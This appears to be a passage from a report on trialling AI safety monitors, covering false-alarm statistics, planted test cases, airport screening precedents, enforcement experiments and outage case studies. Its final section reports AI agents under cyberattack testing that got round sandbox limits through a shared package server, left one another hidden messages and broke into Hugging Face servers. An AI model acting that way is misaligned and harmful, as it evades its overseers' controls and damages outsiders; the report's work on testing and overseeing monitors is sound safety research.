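Benchmark figures look much better than 0.9%. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) examined 510 alarms that small open monitors had raised on recorded agent runs from two benchmarks, ATBench and TraceSafe. Of these alarms, 239 (47%) were false, and the share ranged from 39.4% to 57.9% across four pairings of monitor and benchmark. On a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, only 638 of 4,054 alarms (16%) were false.

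| Benchmark | Monitor | Alarms | False alarms | Share false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | AgentDoG 1.5, 2B | 56 | 30 | 53.6% |
| ATBench | Granite Guardian, 2B | 76 | 44 | 57.9% |
| TraceSafe | AgentDoG, 4B | 269 | 122 | 45.4% |
| TraceSafe | StepGuard, 4B | 109 | 43 | 39.4% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | AgentDoG, 4B | 2,427 | 213 | 8.8% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Granite Guardian, 2B | 1,627 | 425 | 26.1% |

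Two of the monitors appear twice in the same version, and their results differed greatly between datasets. The larger AgentDoG model's share of false alarms was five times as high on TraceSafe as on Agent-SafetyBench. A buyer who saw only one result could easily misjudge the monitor.

Yan and colleagues at one point call the share of alarms that were false a "false-positive rate", but that share is 100% minus precision, and it depends heavily on the base rate. Their numbers do give a minimum for the actual false-positive rate, which is the share of safe runs that were flagged. They ran 1,400 test cases from Agent-SafetyBench three times, so each monitor read at most 4,200 runs. AgentDoG correctly flagged 2,214, so more than half the runs were unsafe and at most 1,986 were safe. It also raised 213 false alarms, so it wrongly flagged at least 10.7% of the safe runs. At that rate, the software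 company's six million sessions would produce more than 640,000 false alarms and at most 60 genuine ones.

The safe and unsafe labels are another weak point, because Yan and colleagues took them from the benchmarks and do not explain how they were assigned. If some labels are wrong, some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct. The runs also did not come from live traffic.

The study mainly aimed to save reviewers time by sorting the alarms so that likely false ones come first. The monitors' own risk scores were useless for this. Of the 27 alarms with the lowest scores, 12 were false, about as many as in a random draw. The researchers' method, which learns from unlabelled alarms and 40 runs known to be safe, put about 23 false alarms in its first 27. This improvement does not justify discarding alarms unread, because a team that discarded the first fifth of the sorted list would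 lose about 39 of the 271 genuine alarms. Yan and colleagues therefore propose using the method to order the review, without changing the monitor's decisions.

### What a quiet trial rules out

Some trials produce no alarms at all, and this still gives some information. Suppose that a false alarm has the same chance *q* of occurring on each day, and that what happens on one day has no influence on the next. The chance of *n* days without one is then (1 − *q*)^*n*. The usual convention is to reject any value of *q* that would have made such a quiet period less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives satisfies (1 − *q*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives

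*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The bound is roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and, for small *q*, the logarithm of 1 − *q* is about −*q*. With 300 quiet days, the upper bound on the chance is about 1% a day.

The bound is loose when there are few observations. Wu's observer had 26 quiet days in shadow mode, which puts an upper bound of about 11% on its daily chance of a false alarm. An observer that raised a false alarm every ten days on average could also have had 26 quiet days. The 12 quiet days in enforcing mode give a bound of about 22%. In the offline tests, the observer caught none of four texts with new kinds of fabrication, so its recall on such texts could be anything up to about 53%. (The shortcut would give 75%, so the full formula is better when *n* is small.) It also raised no alarm on four sound texts, so its false positive rate on such texts could also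 be as high as about 53%.

The formula is valid only if the observations are independent, and in live traffic they often aren't. A fault like the false alarm about star ratings in Wu's first shadow run appears every day or not at all, so 26 days of similar material provide less information than 26 unrelated days. One persistent attacker can also account for most of a month's unsafe sessions.

The monitor must also stay the same throughout the trial. Wu's observer ran in enforcing mode for a total of 68 days without a verdict, which would lower the bound to about 4% if the observer had not changed. However, Wu added a rule partway through, so those days did not all test the same observer. Nor can any formula correct for the text that never reached it.

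### Misses are harder to count than false alarms

The software company's alarm log contains every false alarm. A single day with about 200 of them is enough to estimate the false positive rate to within about 14% of its value. The six misses are among 5,993,946 sessions that nobody has a reason to open, because they raised no alarm.

Suppose that reviewers look for the monitor's misses by reading a random sample of 10,000 unflagged sessions, which takes 833 hours at five minutes each. They have about a 1% chance of finding even one of the six misses. If they find none, the formula for zero events allows a miss rate of up to 3 in 10,000, or about 1,800 misses over the whole month. The company could then say only that the monitor's recall is between 3% and 100%.

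A much larger sample would help, but reviewing it would be impractical. To show that recall is at least 50%, reviewers would have to read about 333,000 unflagged sessions without finding an unsafe one. To show 90%, they would have to read about three million, half of all the traffic, again without finding an unsafe one. A sample that large would probably include about three of the six misses, so it would fail to show 90% recall.

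Random review is more practical for the bank. About 4 in 9,884 of its unflagged conversations are unsafe, around 400 times the rate in the company's traffic. A sample of 10,000 unflagged conversations would contain about four misses, enough to show that they exist and roughly how common they are.

The company can sample more heavily from sessions that scored just below the monitor's threshold and give each of those sessions less weight in the calculation. This finds near misses efficiently, but it reveals little about sessions that the monitor scored as entirely harmless, which may matter most.

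Another way to estimate recall is to run a second monitor of a different design. If the second monitor correctly flags 40 unsafe sessions and the first has flagged 36 of them, the first monitor's estimated recall is 90%. This estimate is too high if both monitors tend to miss the same sessions, as they probably will if their developers trained them on similar examples. The error can be large. In the trial of Nous, this method would put the monitor's recall at 100%, although it had missed most of the attacks in a benchmark test.

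### Planted cases

With planted cases, nobody has to search for the unsafe sessions. If the company plants 300 during the month and the monitor catches 270, the estimated recall is 90%. The margin of error at the usual 95% confidence is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 300) ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4 percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases. Ten planted sessions a day among 200,000 add almost nothing to the reviewers' work, and they tell the company more about recall than 10,000 randomly chosen sessions could.

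The company has to keep the planted cases out of its other figures. Counting the 270 planted catches with the 54 real ones would raise the precision figure from 0.9% to about 5%. Five out of six unsafe sessions that reviewers see would be planted, so reviewers may start to assume that a real one is planted too.

A more serious problem is that the margin of 3.4 points covers only random sampling error, and is valid only if the planted cases resemble the real ones. Planted copies of old incidents would have made Wu's observer look perfect, because the fabrications it missed were of new kinds. Suppose that the company's monitor catches 90% of familiar attacks but only 20% of new ones, and that four in ten real attacks are new. Its true recall is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 20%, or 62%. A trial that planted only familiar attacks would put recall at about 90%, and planting more of them would narrow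 the margin around that wrong figure.

Counting versions of the same attack as separate cases causes a related error. If a tester writes ten attacks and has a language model produce thirty versions of each, the company has 300 planted cases but perhaps not much more evidence than ten would give. Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of versions of each attack and *ρ* measures how alike the results within one group are, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 30 and *ρ* = 0.5, the 300 cases give about as much evidence as 19 independent ones, and the margin of error grows from 3.4 points to about 13.

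A monitor may also react to signs that a session is planted, such as a new test account or unusually tidy writing. The company can check this by planting harmless sessions with the same signs. If the monitor flags those too, it is probably reacting to the signs rather than the danger.

### Airport screening as a precedent

Airports have used planted cases in live work for many years. *Threat image projection* (TIP) inserts stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the stream of images a security officer inspects. If the officer reports the threat, the system reveals that it was a test. Planted sessions address the same problem for monitors. Real targets are so rare that ordinary work produces almost no evidence of whether an officer or a monitor would catch one.

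The rules for TIP show what a working design has to cover. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EC) No 23/2008* (2008) called for a minimum and a maximum share of planted images, and for regular additions to the image library so that officers would not learn to recognise them. The Commission kept the detailed requirements secret because people could use them to get round the checks. For the same reason, the software company should not show its planted cases to the monitor's supplier before the trial.

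The European Commission (2015) later distinguished two techniques in its rules. One projects only the image of a threat into the image of a real passenger's bag. The other shows a complete stored image of a bag with a threat in it, and airports may use it only where the officer cannot see the actual bags. Similarly, the software company can add an unsafe action to a copy of a real session that only the monitor reads, or it can stage a whole session with the live agent. Changing the copy cannot affect the agent, but the added action may not fit the rest of the session.

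Under the same rules, officers must get no warning that a planted image is coming, and TIP must not impair the X-ray machine's normal operation. An officer should not see the same complete image again within 12 months. The system must notify officers of hits, misses, and reports they make when no threat was projected. It stores each officer's results for at least 12 months. National authorities must check regularly that the images are realistic and up to date.

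Even so, many of the images are unconvincing. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screening officers at a European airport rate 600 planted images from 14 of the airport's machines. The officers judged 34% unrealistic because the threat seemed to pass through another object, seemed to lie at an odd angle, or was somewhere no attacker would have put it. The share was 65% when the threat lay among loose items in a tray and 8% when it was inside a bag. Threats looked more realistic in crowded, complex bags, presumably because it is hard to tell which items lie above others.

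Officers at that airport caught 88% of planted images. Riz à Porta and colleagues think this probably overstates how many real threats they would catch, since an unrealistic image should be easier to spot. They still find the scores useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on planted images also do better in a separate certification test. This suggests treating a monitor's absolute score with caution and trusting comparisons somewhat more, such as last month's recall against this month's on the same kinds of case. A comparison between suppliers can still be misleading if one has trained its monitor on cases like the planted ones.

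The choice of images also affects the score. *Aviation Security* (2016), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at American airports, may replace images that nearly every officer spots with harder ones. It also re-examines images that officers often miss, in case they are unfairly difficult. This is sensible for training, but the hit rate then depends partly on how difficult the agency thinks the images should be. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) recommends using a large library of images that represents the items officers have to find, and pooling enough results before judging anyone.

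GAO also found that nearly 14% of American airports had sent in no TIP results in the 2013 fiscal year. The TSA blamed software problems, which had kept planted images switched off for long periods on new X-ray machines. A company running a trial should therefore count how many planted cases the monitor received as well as how many it caught. Otherwise, the company may mistake a broken delivery system for a month without misses.

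The TSA had a different problem with tests in which people carried prohibited items through checkpoints. In 2015 it had a contractor repeat these tests at 40 airports, and officers did worse than when local staff ran them. According to GAO, early findings suggested that the local tests had not stayed secret. Some airports had trouble finding testers whom the officers would not recognise. The gap narrowed after the TSA began discussing the contractor's results with airport managers more often. Unlike TIP, these tests involved real objects and whole checkpoints, but they show that people can score better on the same test when they know who is running it.

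Planted cases can test the company's reviewers at the same time as its monitor. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that people overlook rare targets more often than common ones. A reviewer who sees more than a hundred false alarms for each real one is in a similar position to an airport security officer. If the monitor flags 270 of 300 planted sessions and the reviewers recognise 240 of those as unsafe, the monitor's recall is 90% but the combined recall is 80%.

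### Measuring the effect of enforcement

In enforcing mode, the company also wants to know what the monitor changes. Comparing this month with last month is unreliable, since a new version of the agent or a holiday could also change the results. To solve this, a computer randomly assigns each session to one of two groups, or *arms*, and the monitor can block actions in only one of them. Other influences then affect both arms alike, apart from random variation.

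Suppose the agent itself declines requests in 1.0% of sessions, and the company wants to know whether adding the monitor raises the share of sessions with a refusal to 1.1%. The shadow trial suggests a rise of that size, since the monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of safe sessions. But the real effect may differ, because the agent would have refused some of the blocked actions anyway, and some users will rephrase a blocked request and be blocked again.

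With *a* as the old rate and *b* as the new one, the approximate number of sessions for each arm is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [*a*(1 − *a*) + *b*(1 − *b*)] / (*b* − *a*)²

The figure 1.96 limits the chance of announcing a change that does not exist to 5%. The figure 0.84 gives the trial a *power* of 80%, meaning that it will detect a real change of this size four times out of five. For a rise from 1.0% to 1.1%, the result is about 163,000 sessions per arm. Larger effects need far fewer:

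| Refusals rise from 1.0% to | Sessions per arm |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | about 163,000 |
| 1.2% | about 43,000 |
| 1.5% | about 7,700 |
| 2.0% | about 2,300 |

If the software company splits its traffic equally, it has enough sessions in less than two days. With a 1% canary, only 2,000 sessions a day are in enforcing mode. Because the other arm is so large, 86,000 enforced sessions are enough, but collecting them takes about six weeks. A 5% canary would take about nine days. With 1,000 conversations in its monthly canary, the bank can reliably detect a rise in refusals only if they go from 1% to about 2.4%.

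Assigning whole accounts is better for the same reasons as in a canary, but it requires a larger trial. If each account has ten sessions and their results are slightly correlated (*ρ* = 0.1), the formula for groups of similar cases shows that the company needs 1.9 times as many sessions, or about 310,000 per arm.

It is harder to establish whether the monitor prevents harm. If traffic is split equally for 30 days, each arm gets about 30 unsafe sessions. If the monitor stops 27 of those in its arm, the difference is convincing, provided the company also has another way to find unsafe sessions, such as users' complaints. A canary with 1% of traffic will probably include fewer than one unsafe session a month, which is too few to show any benefit.

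### Looking at the results early

A company should check the results of a live trial every day, but stopping as soon as one check shows a "significant" difference raises the risk of a false finding. That risk is 5% if the company tests the results only once, at the end. With five evenly spaced checks at the same threshold, it rises to about 14%, with ten to about 19%, and with twenty to about 25%. If the tool has no effect, a team that checks daily for a month and stops at the first significant result has a more than one in four chance of reporting one.

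The simplest correction is to divide the 5% equally among the looks. With 30 looks, the threshold at each would be about 0.17%. This is stricter than necessary, because Tuesday's results contain most of the data from Monday. Medical researchers often use the O'Brien–Fleming method instead, which requires very strong evidence at early looks and less at later ones. With five looks, the last threshold is about 4%, and the trial needs only about 3% more sessions than one with a single look. The company has to choose the number of looks, or a rule for dividing the 5% over time, before it sees any results.

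A stop rule that protects users needs a similar calculation, although the consequences of an error are different. Suppose the company runs a canary of 1% and expects two wrongful blocks a day. If it suspends the trial after six in one day, three times the expected number, chance alone would end about 39% of month-long trials in which nothing was wrong. With a limit of eight, that falls to about 3%. If a fault raised wrongful blocks to ten a day, the company would still have about a 78% chance of stopping on the first day and about 95% by the end of the second. It might nonetheless prefer the limit of six if returning to shadow mode is only a small setback and a wrongful block can destroy a user's work.

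## What happens when the tool fails, and how does this differ from physical infrastructure?

A monitor can fail by missing danger, flooding reviewers with alarms, blocking legitimate work, bringing down the system it is attached to, or leaking the data it reads. A rule that stops the trial only after too many wrongful blocks won't stop it when the monitor is missing fraud or sending customers' conversations to the wrong place. An organisation needs to know what each failure would do, and who would notice it, before it connects an unproven tool to a live system.

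Protective software has caused some very large outages in recent years, and one of the more careful trials of an unproven warning system took place on passenger flights. Both facts weaken one argument for going ahead anyway, which is that trials on AI systems are safer than trials on bridges, aircraft or power plants because nothing collapses and staff can restore software within minutes. The argument is largely true of a monitor that only reads.

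### Who suffers, and who finds out

| Failure | Who is harmed first | How soon anyone notices |
|---|---|---|
| Misses danger | The person whose money or data the AI system gives away | When that person complains, which may be never |
| Floods reviewers | The reviewers, then people whose cases wait in the queue | The same day |
| Blocks legitimate work | The customer or employee whose request it stops | The customer at once, the operator only if someone complains or counts |
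| Brings down the system | Everyone who uses the system | Within minutes |
| Leaks what it reads | The people whose conversations it exposes | Often only when an outsider finds or uses the data |

A monitor's misses do more harm when people rely on it. Suppose the bank's compliance staff used to find half of all unsafe conversations by reading them, and stop reading once the monitor is on. Customers are better off if the monitor catches 80%. But if fraudsters change their approach and it catches only 20%, the bank has replaced a better check with a worse one, and the short alarm log makes the change look like an improvement. A belief in safety that the evidence does not support is called *false assurance*.

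A surge in false alarms is easy to notice, but it causes reviewers to miss unsafe sessions. The software company's monitor raises about 200 alarms a day, which keeps three reviewers busy. If an update increased its false positive rate from 0.1% to 1%, it would raise about 2,000 a day. The reviewers would notice on the first morning, but until someone fixed the problem, they could open only one alarm in ten. They would find an unsafe session every five or six days instead of nearly two a day.

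Shadow mode doesn't protect against leaks, because the monitor still reads every conversation. The bank can switch off a leaking monitor in seconds, but it can't retrieve a conversation that someone has already copied.

### Beside the system or in its path

Engineers fit sensors to ageing bridges to find damage that inspectors cannot see. One such sensor, the strain gauge, measures how far steel stretches. Steel stretches by about five millionths of its length for every megapascal of stress, so a lorry that adds 20 megapascals to a girder produces a reading of about 100 millionths. Warming the girder by 10°C can stretch it by about 120 millionths, so the software has to correct for temperature or it will raise false alarms on sunny days.

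An acoustic sensor picks up the pulse of sound that a steel wire gives off when it snaps inside a cable. Engineers can locate the break by comparing the pulse's arrival times at two sensors. If the sensors are a distance *L* apart, with the break between them, and sound travels along the cable at speed *v*, a delay of *t* between the arrivals puts the break at

(*L* − *v* × *t*) / 2

from the nearer sensor. With sensors 50 metres apart, a speed of 5,000 metres per second and a delay of four thousandths of a second, the break is 15 metres away.

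If a gauge fails, the bridge still carries its traffic, because the gauge never supported any of the load. Engineers lose information, and they may take the silence of a failed acoustic sensor to mean that no wires in the cable have broken. They can test the sensor by snapping a pencil lead against the steel, which makes a small pulse like that of a breaking wire and so serves as a planted case. Apart from the work of fitting the sensors, trying out a new type of sensor on a bridge is about as safe as a live trial can be.

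That changes when the operator uses the sensors to make decisions. A barrier that closes the road at every alarm can strand traffic. More seriously, an operator might keep a weak bridge open because the sensors are supposed to give warning. Although a sensor supports no load, its failure could then contribute to a disaster.

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots of other aircraft, is a harder case because a wrong instruction could cause a collision. TCAS sends radio queries to nearby aircraft and calculates their distance and altitude from the replies. It divides the distance by the closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest. Two aircraft six nautical miles apart and closing at 900 knots have 24 seconds. TCAS first issues a traffic advisory, which helps the pilot look for the other aircraft (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic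 Alert and Collision Avoidance System*). If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, such as an instruction to climb, 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision. The pilot has to fly the manoeuvre because TCAS does not take control.

Aviation authorities already had reason to distrust staged tests. A later booklet by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recounts that several collision-avoidance systems of the late 1960s and early 1970s worked properly in staged encounters. But the agency and the airlines concluded that they would raise too many unnecessary alarms in the crowded airspace around airports, and that pilots would stop believing the alarms.

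The first airline trial of TCAS therefore kept the displays out of the pilots' sight, so the system was effectively running in shadow mode. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours on scheduled passenger flights. Observers from the aviation industry watched how the system performed, and analysts later used the recorded data to assess whether its advisories were suitable.

The proceedings of the FAA's *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System Symposium* (1982) report that TCAS issued only 25 resolution advisories against airborne aircraft in a total of 928 hours, about one every 37 hours. Some observers watched the displays all day and saw nothing. The FAA responded by planning a larger deployment of 10 to 18 units on two or three airlines. It did not know how often TCAS might display a wrong instruction. Kenneth Hunt, its director of flight operations, said that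 in the next trials pilots would probably follow an advisory only if they could see the other aircraft and confirm the manoeuvre was right.

In 1987 Piedmont flew an improved version for about 1,200 hours with the displays visible, and pilots could act on the advisories. United and Northwest later added about 4,500 hours between them. If a TCAS unit had gone blank during any of these trials, the crew would still have had air traffic control and their own eyes, as on any flight without TCAS.

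Even with its displays hidden, TCAS had to query other aircraft on a radio frequency that air traffic control also uses. Kuchar and Drumm describe later rules meant to stop all nearby TCAS units from together taking up more than 2% of the available time of any aircraft's transponder, the device that replies to these queries. A monitor in shadow mode can similarly interfere with the assistant it watches if the two share a database or server.

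A software tool can also be in the path of operation without its owners knowing. Cloudflare runs a network between many websites and their visitors, and its firewall inspects requests for attacks. The company tests new firewall rules with an internal tool before offering them to customers. Cloudflare (2025) reports that, before its outage on 5 December, its engineers were increasing how much of each request the firewall could inspect, to protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability. The testing tool did not support the larger size, so the engineers switched it off. Nobody needed it at the time, and they believed it had no effect on customers' traffic.

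Within about a minute, websites that accounted for 28% of the traffic Cloudflare served were returning errors. An older version of the *proxy*, the program that handles requests, correctly skipped the test rules but then tried to process results that didn't exist, so it failed on every request to the affected sites. The fault had existed for years. Engineers had used the same emergency switch many times, but never on that type of rule. They reversed the change, and the outage ended after about 25 minutes.

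The testing tool did not control customers' traffic, yet removing it stopped that traffic. The bank could have the same problem with a monitor in shadow mode if the assistant's code requires a verdict from it, even one the assistant doesn't use. The bank can check for this on a test copy of the assistant by disconnecting the monitor, slowing its responses and sending the assistant malformed verdicts.

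### Restoring the software and repairing the harm

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a security program that looks for signs of attack on customers' computers. Part of it runs in the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, where a fault can crash the whole machine. It also loads early in the start-up process to catch malware that starts early. The company updates it with small files of attack patterns, which contain data but no program code.

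CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash of July 2024 to a sensor that supplied only 20 values to compare with a type of pattern that had 21 fields. The company had introduced this type in February, but the mismatch did no harm for months because every pattern of that type had a wildcard in the last field, which matched any value. On 19 July the company released a pattern that required a particular value there. The sensor tried to read a twenty-first value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

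CrowdStrike corrected the file within 78 minutes. *Revised statement on Falcon content* (2024), a blog's copy of a notice to customers, gives timestamps of 04:09 UTC for the faulty version and 05:27 for the good one. But many computers could not stay online long enough to receive the corrected file, and their owners had to apply a workaround. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), customers and partners brought many systems back within hours. On 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99% as many sensors were online as before the update. The number online normally varies by about 1% from week to week, so recovery was nearly complete.

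The file could therefore be restored in minutes, as promised, but many machines that had loaded it could not. A rollback works only if the broken system can still receive instructions. The bank's engineers will have a similar problem if they log in through the service that the monitor has brought down. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* describes such a dependency involving the company's own security products. The company has since built backup ways of authorising staff on 18 important services.

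Agents make a monitor's failures harder to reverse. If the bank's assistant sends money to a fraudster because the monitor passed the payment, switching the monitor off will not bring the money back. A wrongful block can also do permanent damage. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each batch from the old one before writing it to the new one. A monitor that stops the agent between the two steps may destroy records that would otherwise have survived. This is an argument against such agents as well as such monitors, but a trial has to work with the agent the organisation uses.

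Physical harm can also be temporary. A false alarm that closes a bridge for an hour only delays drivers. Whether the particular action can be reversed matters more than whether the system is physical, and a bank transfer may be harder to reverse than a road closure.

### One fault in every copy

Bridge sensors often fail one at a time, from a loose cable or a little water, whereas copies of a program that load the same file can all fail together. Suppose an operator has 1,000 sensors, each with a 1% chance of failing in a given month. If they fail independently, about ten will break each month, and losing all of them at once is practically impossible. If instead there is a 1% chance each month that a faulty file breaks them all, the average is still ten failures a month, but all 1,000 fail together about once every eight years and none fail in most months.

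CrowdStrike sent out its July file without releasing it to a small group first. In its analysis, the company concluded that files of this type should start with such a "canary" release and then go out in stages, with a check on the effects before each stage.

Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025 had a similar pattern, and it is the closest of these cases to a failing AI monitor. The company uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a *bot*, an automated visitor, and customers can block requests based on the score. The model relies on a file that lists its *features*, the traits of a request it uses. Cloudflare rebuilds this file every few minutes and sends it to the whole network because attackers change their tactics quickly (Cloudflare, 2025).

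That morning engineers had changed the access permissions on a database. A query that had listed the columns of one set of tables now also listed those of a second set, so the feature file filled with duplicates. The proxy had reserved memory for 200 features, well above the roughly 60 in normal use. The new file exceeded that limit, and the newer version of the proxy stopped with an error instead of keeping the old file. Websites across the network became unavailable, as did a login service that other companies used to give their staff access to internal applications.

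Cloudflare now releases most configuration changes gradually. According to *Code Orange*, published in 2026, the company also follows a principle it calls "fail stale": a system that cannot read a new file keeps using the last good one. If there is no good file, the system fails open or fails closed, depending on which does less harm. For bot detection, Cloudflare chose to fail open.

Failing stale would suit a bank whose supplier sends a defective set of rules, because the bank could keep using yesterday's rules, which are better than none. It can't help if the monitor's server stops responding, because a verdict on an earlier conversation can't be applied to a new one. Work to make systems safer also carries risks. Cloudflare (2026) traces another outage, on 20 February 2026, to a change in this same programme that was meant to replace a risky manual process.

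Slower updates also leave known faults uncorrected for longer. After a near-collision over Japan in 2001 and a fatal collision at Überlingen, Germany, in 2002, specialists revised the rules by which TCAS reverses an instruction. According to the FAA's booklet, the new standard was not approved until June 2008, and the first units were expected in service in 2010 or 2011. The maker of an AI monitor could send every customer a correction on the day it discovers a new kind of attack, but it could also send them all a serious mistake through the same system.

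### Loud failures and silent ones

The feature file caused two failures on 18 November. Customers on the newer proxy got visible errors. The older proxy kept running but gave every request a score of zero, which marked all traffic as bots. Customers who had rules to block bots turned away large numbers of real visitors, while those who did not use the score noticed nothing.

A zero caused wrongful blocks here only because a low score meant danger. On many AI monitors, a high score means danger. If one of those gave every conversation a zero, it would pass them all and the day would look unusually calm. The bank can guard against both problems by having the monitor return an explicit error instead of a score whenever it can't assess a conversation.

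Even an obvious failure can be hard to diagnose. An automated test at Cloudflare detected the problem three minutes after the first errors on customers' traffic, but staff were confident of the cause only at 13:37, about two hours later. The database update had reached only some of the database's servers, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's public status page, which another company hosts, also went down, apparently by coincidence, and staff suspected an attack. The company's debugging tools slowed the network further because they used a lot of processing power to attach extra information to every error. A correct file went out at 14:30, and the last services recovered at 17:06.

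The silent failure in the CrowdStrike case happened before any computer crashed. The company's Content Validator is a program that checks new pattern files before release, much as an evaluation tool checks a model. It was designed on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values, and it passed the faulty file. In its preliminary review, CrowdStrike (2024) says it released the file based on the validator's check, the original tests and earlier successful releases.

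The original tests, including 12 automated cases, and the patterns in the earlier releases had all used a wildcard in the twenty-first field, so none of them could have revealed the fault. Although these successes sound like three independent reasons for confidence, they provided no evidence about a pattern that used that last field differently.

A bridge sensor is easier to check than an AI monitor in one respect, because engineers can drive a lorry of known weight across the bridge and calculate what the gauge should read. The bank has no formula for the right verdict on a conversation. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that these systems serve open-ended purposes and can respond differently to the same input, which makes it hard to trace an outcome to a design choice. They draw partly on medicine, where doctors and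 patients report suspected side effects to central databases. Such reports helped to reveal heart inflammation after some COVID-19 vaccinations. The bank's nearest equivalent is its complaints department. If complaints about unexplained disclosures go to a team that doesn't know about the trial, the monitor's misses will stay hidden.

### When people and systems respond

Pilots and air traffic controllers changed their behaviour when the collision-avoidance system TCAS came into general use, whereas a girder behaves the same way with a gauge attached. Congress had made TCAS compulsory for larger airliners in 1987, after a fatal collision over Cerritos, California, and the FAA then ran a large field trial. When the Flight Safety Foundation (1992) reported the trial's interim results, about 70% of American airliners had the system.

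The FAA surveyed 2,400 pilots and 1,700 controllers. They reported 359 cases of unnecessary advisories while pilots were following normal procedures, 86 altitude deviations of more than 1,000 feet and 30 abandoned landing approaches. Investigators analysed 23 of the deviations and found that only five exceeded 1,000 feet. Controllers disliked TCAS more than pilots did, and some wanted it switched off or returned to a lower level of authority, where it would issue only traffic advisories.

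Many false alarms occurred when one aircraft climbed quickly towards another and levelled off 1,000 feet below it, as procedures allowed. TCAS projected the climb in a straight line. In one typical encounter, the lower aircraft started to level off when it was 1,780 feet below the other. TCAS instructed the upper aircraft to climb when the gap was 1,500 feet, and did not detect the levelling-off until the gap was 1,150 feet.

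Pilots then added to the disruption. Earlier analysis of radar data had suggested that following an advisory would require an altitude change of less than 300 feet in 90% of cases, but the FAA found that pilots often moved much further. Some apparently believed that an instruction to climb meant going to the next permitted altitude, 1,000 feet up. A pilot avoiding another plane could also come too close to a third aircraft. Piedmont's hidden displays could not have revealed these problems, because nobody in the cockpit was responding to them.

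TCAS was still worth having. The FAA's safety study estimated that it would cause some dangerous near-collisions but reduce the total to less than a tenth of what it would be without TCAS. The estimate depends partly on pilots responding to its advisories as intended. In both the Japanese near-collision and the Überlingen accident, pilots manoeuvred in the opposite direction to the advisory.

An AI monitor prompts more varied responses than a sensor on a bridge. Fraudsters and reviewers adapt to its verdicts, and employees may find ways around it if it blocks their work. Training an AI system against the monitor's verdicts can also make those verdicts less informative. A bridge is a safer place for a trial in this respect, because a working sensor's readings will probably still mean the same thing a month later.

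### Authority and coupling

A tool's *authority* and *coupling* predict the harm it can do better than whether its host system is physical. Authority is what happens as a result of the tool's verdicts, and coupling is how much the host system depends on the tool to keep running.

| | System keeps running if the tool fails | Tool failure or removal can stop the system |
|---|---|---|
| **Verdicts change nothing** | TCAS with hidden displays; a bridge gauge whose readings engineers only record | Cloudflare's firewall testing tool |
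| **Verdicts have consequences** | TCAS with visible displays | Cloudflare's bot detection; CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor |

Both examples in the safest position are on physical hosts, while the three tools that caused outages are all software. This does not show that software is generally more dangerous, because companies write detailed reports about their worst failures and rarely about tools that worked. The cases therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often. None of these tools monitored an AI system, but the faults were in files, permissions and error handling, which AI monitors also have.

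The physical setting still affects whether a system can safely stop. A bank's assistant can stop for an hour with little damage, but an aircraft in flight can't. When an AI system runs inside physical plant, the trial is both an AI trial and an infrastructure trial, so the two can no longer be compared as separate things. For example, if an AI system controls the pumps and valves of a waterworks and a monitor wrongly blocks a command to open a relief valve, pressure may keep rising. A fail-closed design that freezes every command when the monitor breaks could be more dangerous than letting the commands through. The engineers have to decide in advance what state the plant should go to if the monitor fails, and a separate mechanism should be able to take it there without either the AI system or the monitor.

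Authority also includes what people do because they trust the tool, even if its verdicts go nowhere. The bank might see a quiet month and give its assistant wider permissions. If a wider permission makes each unsafe action *k* times as costly, and the number of attempts stays the same, the monitor has to stop at least

1 − 1/*k*

of them just to keep losses at the level they would have had without it. Suppose the bank raises the assistant's refund limit from £50 to £500, and fraudsters always take the maximum. The monitor then needs a recall of 90%. With its actual recall of 80%, losses would double. If the monitor is still in shadow mode, it stops nothing and they rise tenfold.

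## What safeguards keep a trial from causing harm?

In July and August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI each disclosed that AI models under test had acted against real people or companies. All three were measuring how well the models could carry out cyberattacks, so they ran them without the safeguards that come with released products. A trial of a monitor is much milder than these tests of AI systems, but the incidents are the best evidence so far of how a test can hurt outsiders, and they explain most of the safeguards that a monitor trial needs.

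### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Agents running on these models were allowed to attack practice targets and install software packages from an internal server, but not to use the internet or communicate with one another. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents had no direct internet connection, but this restriction was not enough because many of them shared the package server, which had its own internet connection and contained flaws that nobody knew about.

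METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave one another messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. METR evaluates AI models independently of their developers, and three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices for this investigation.

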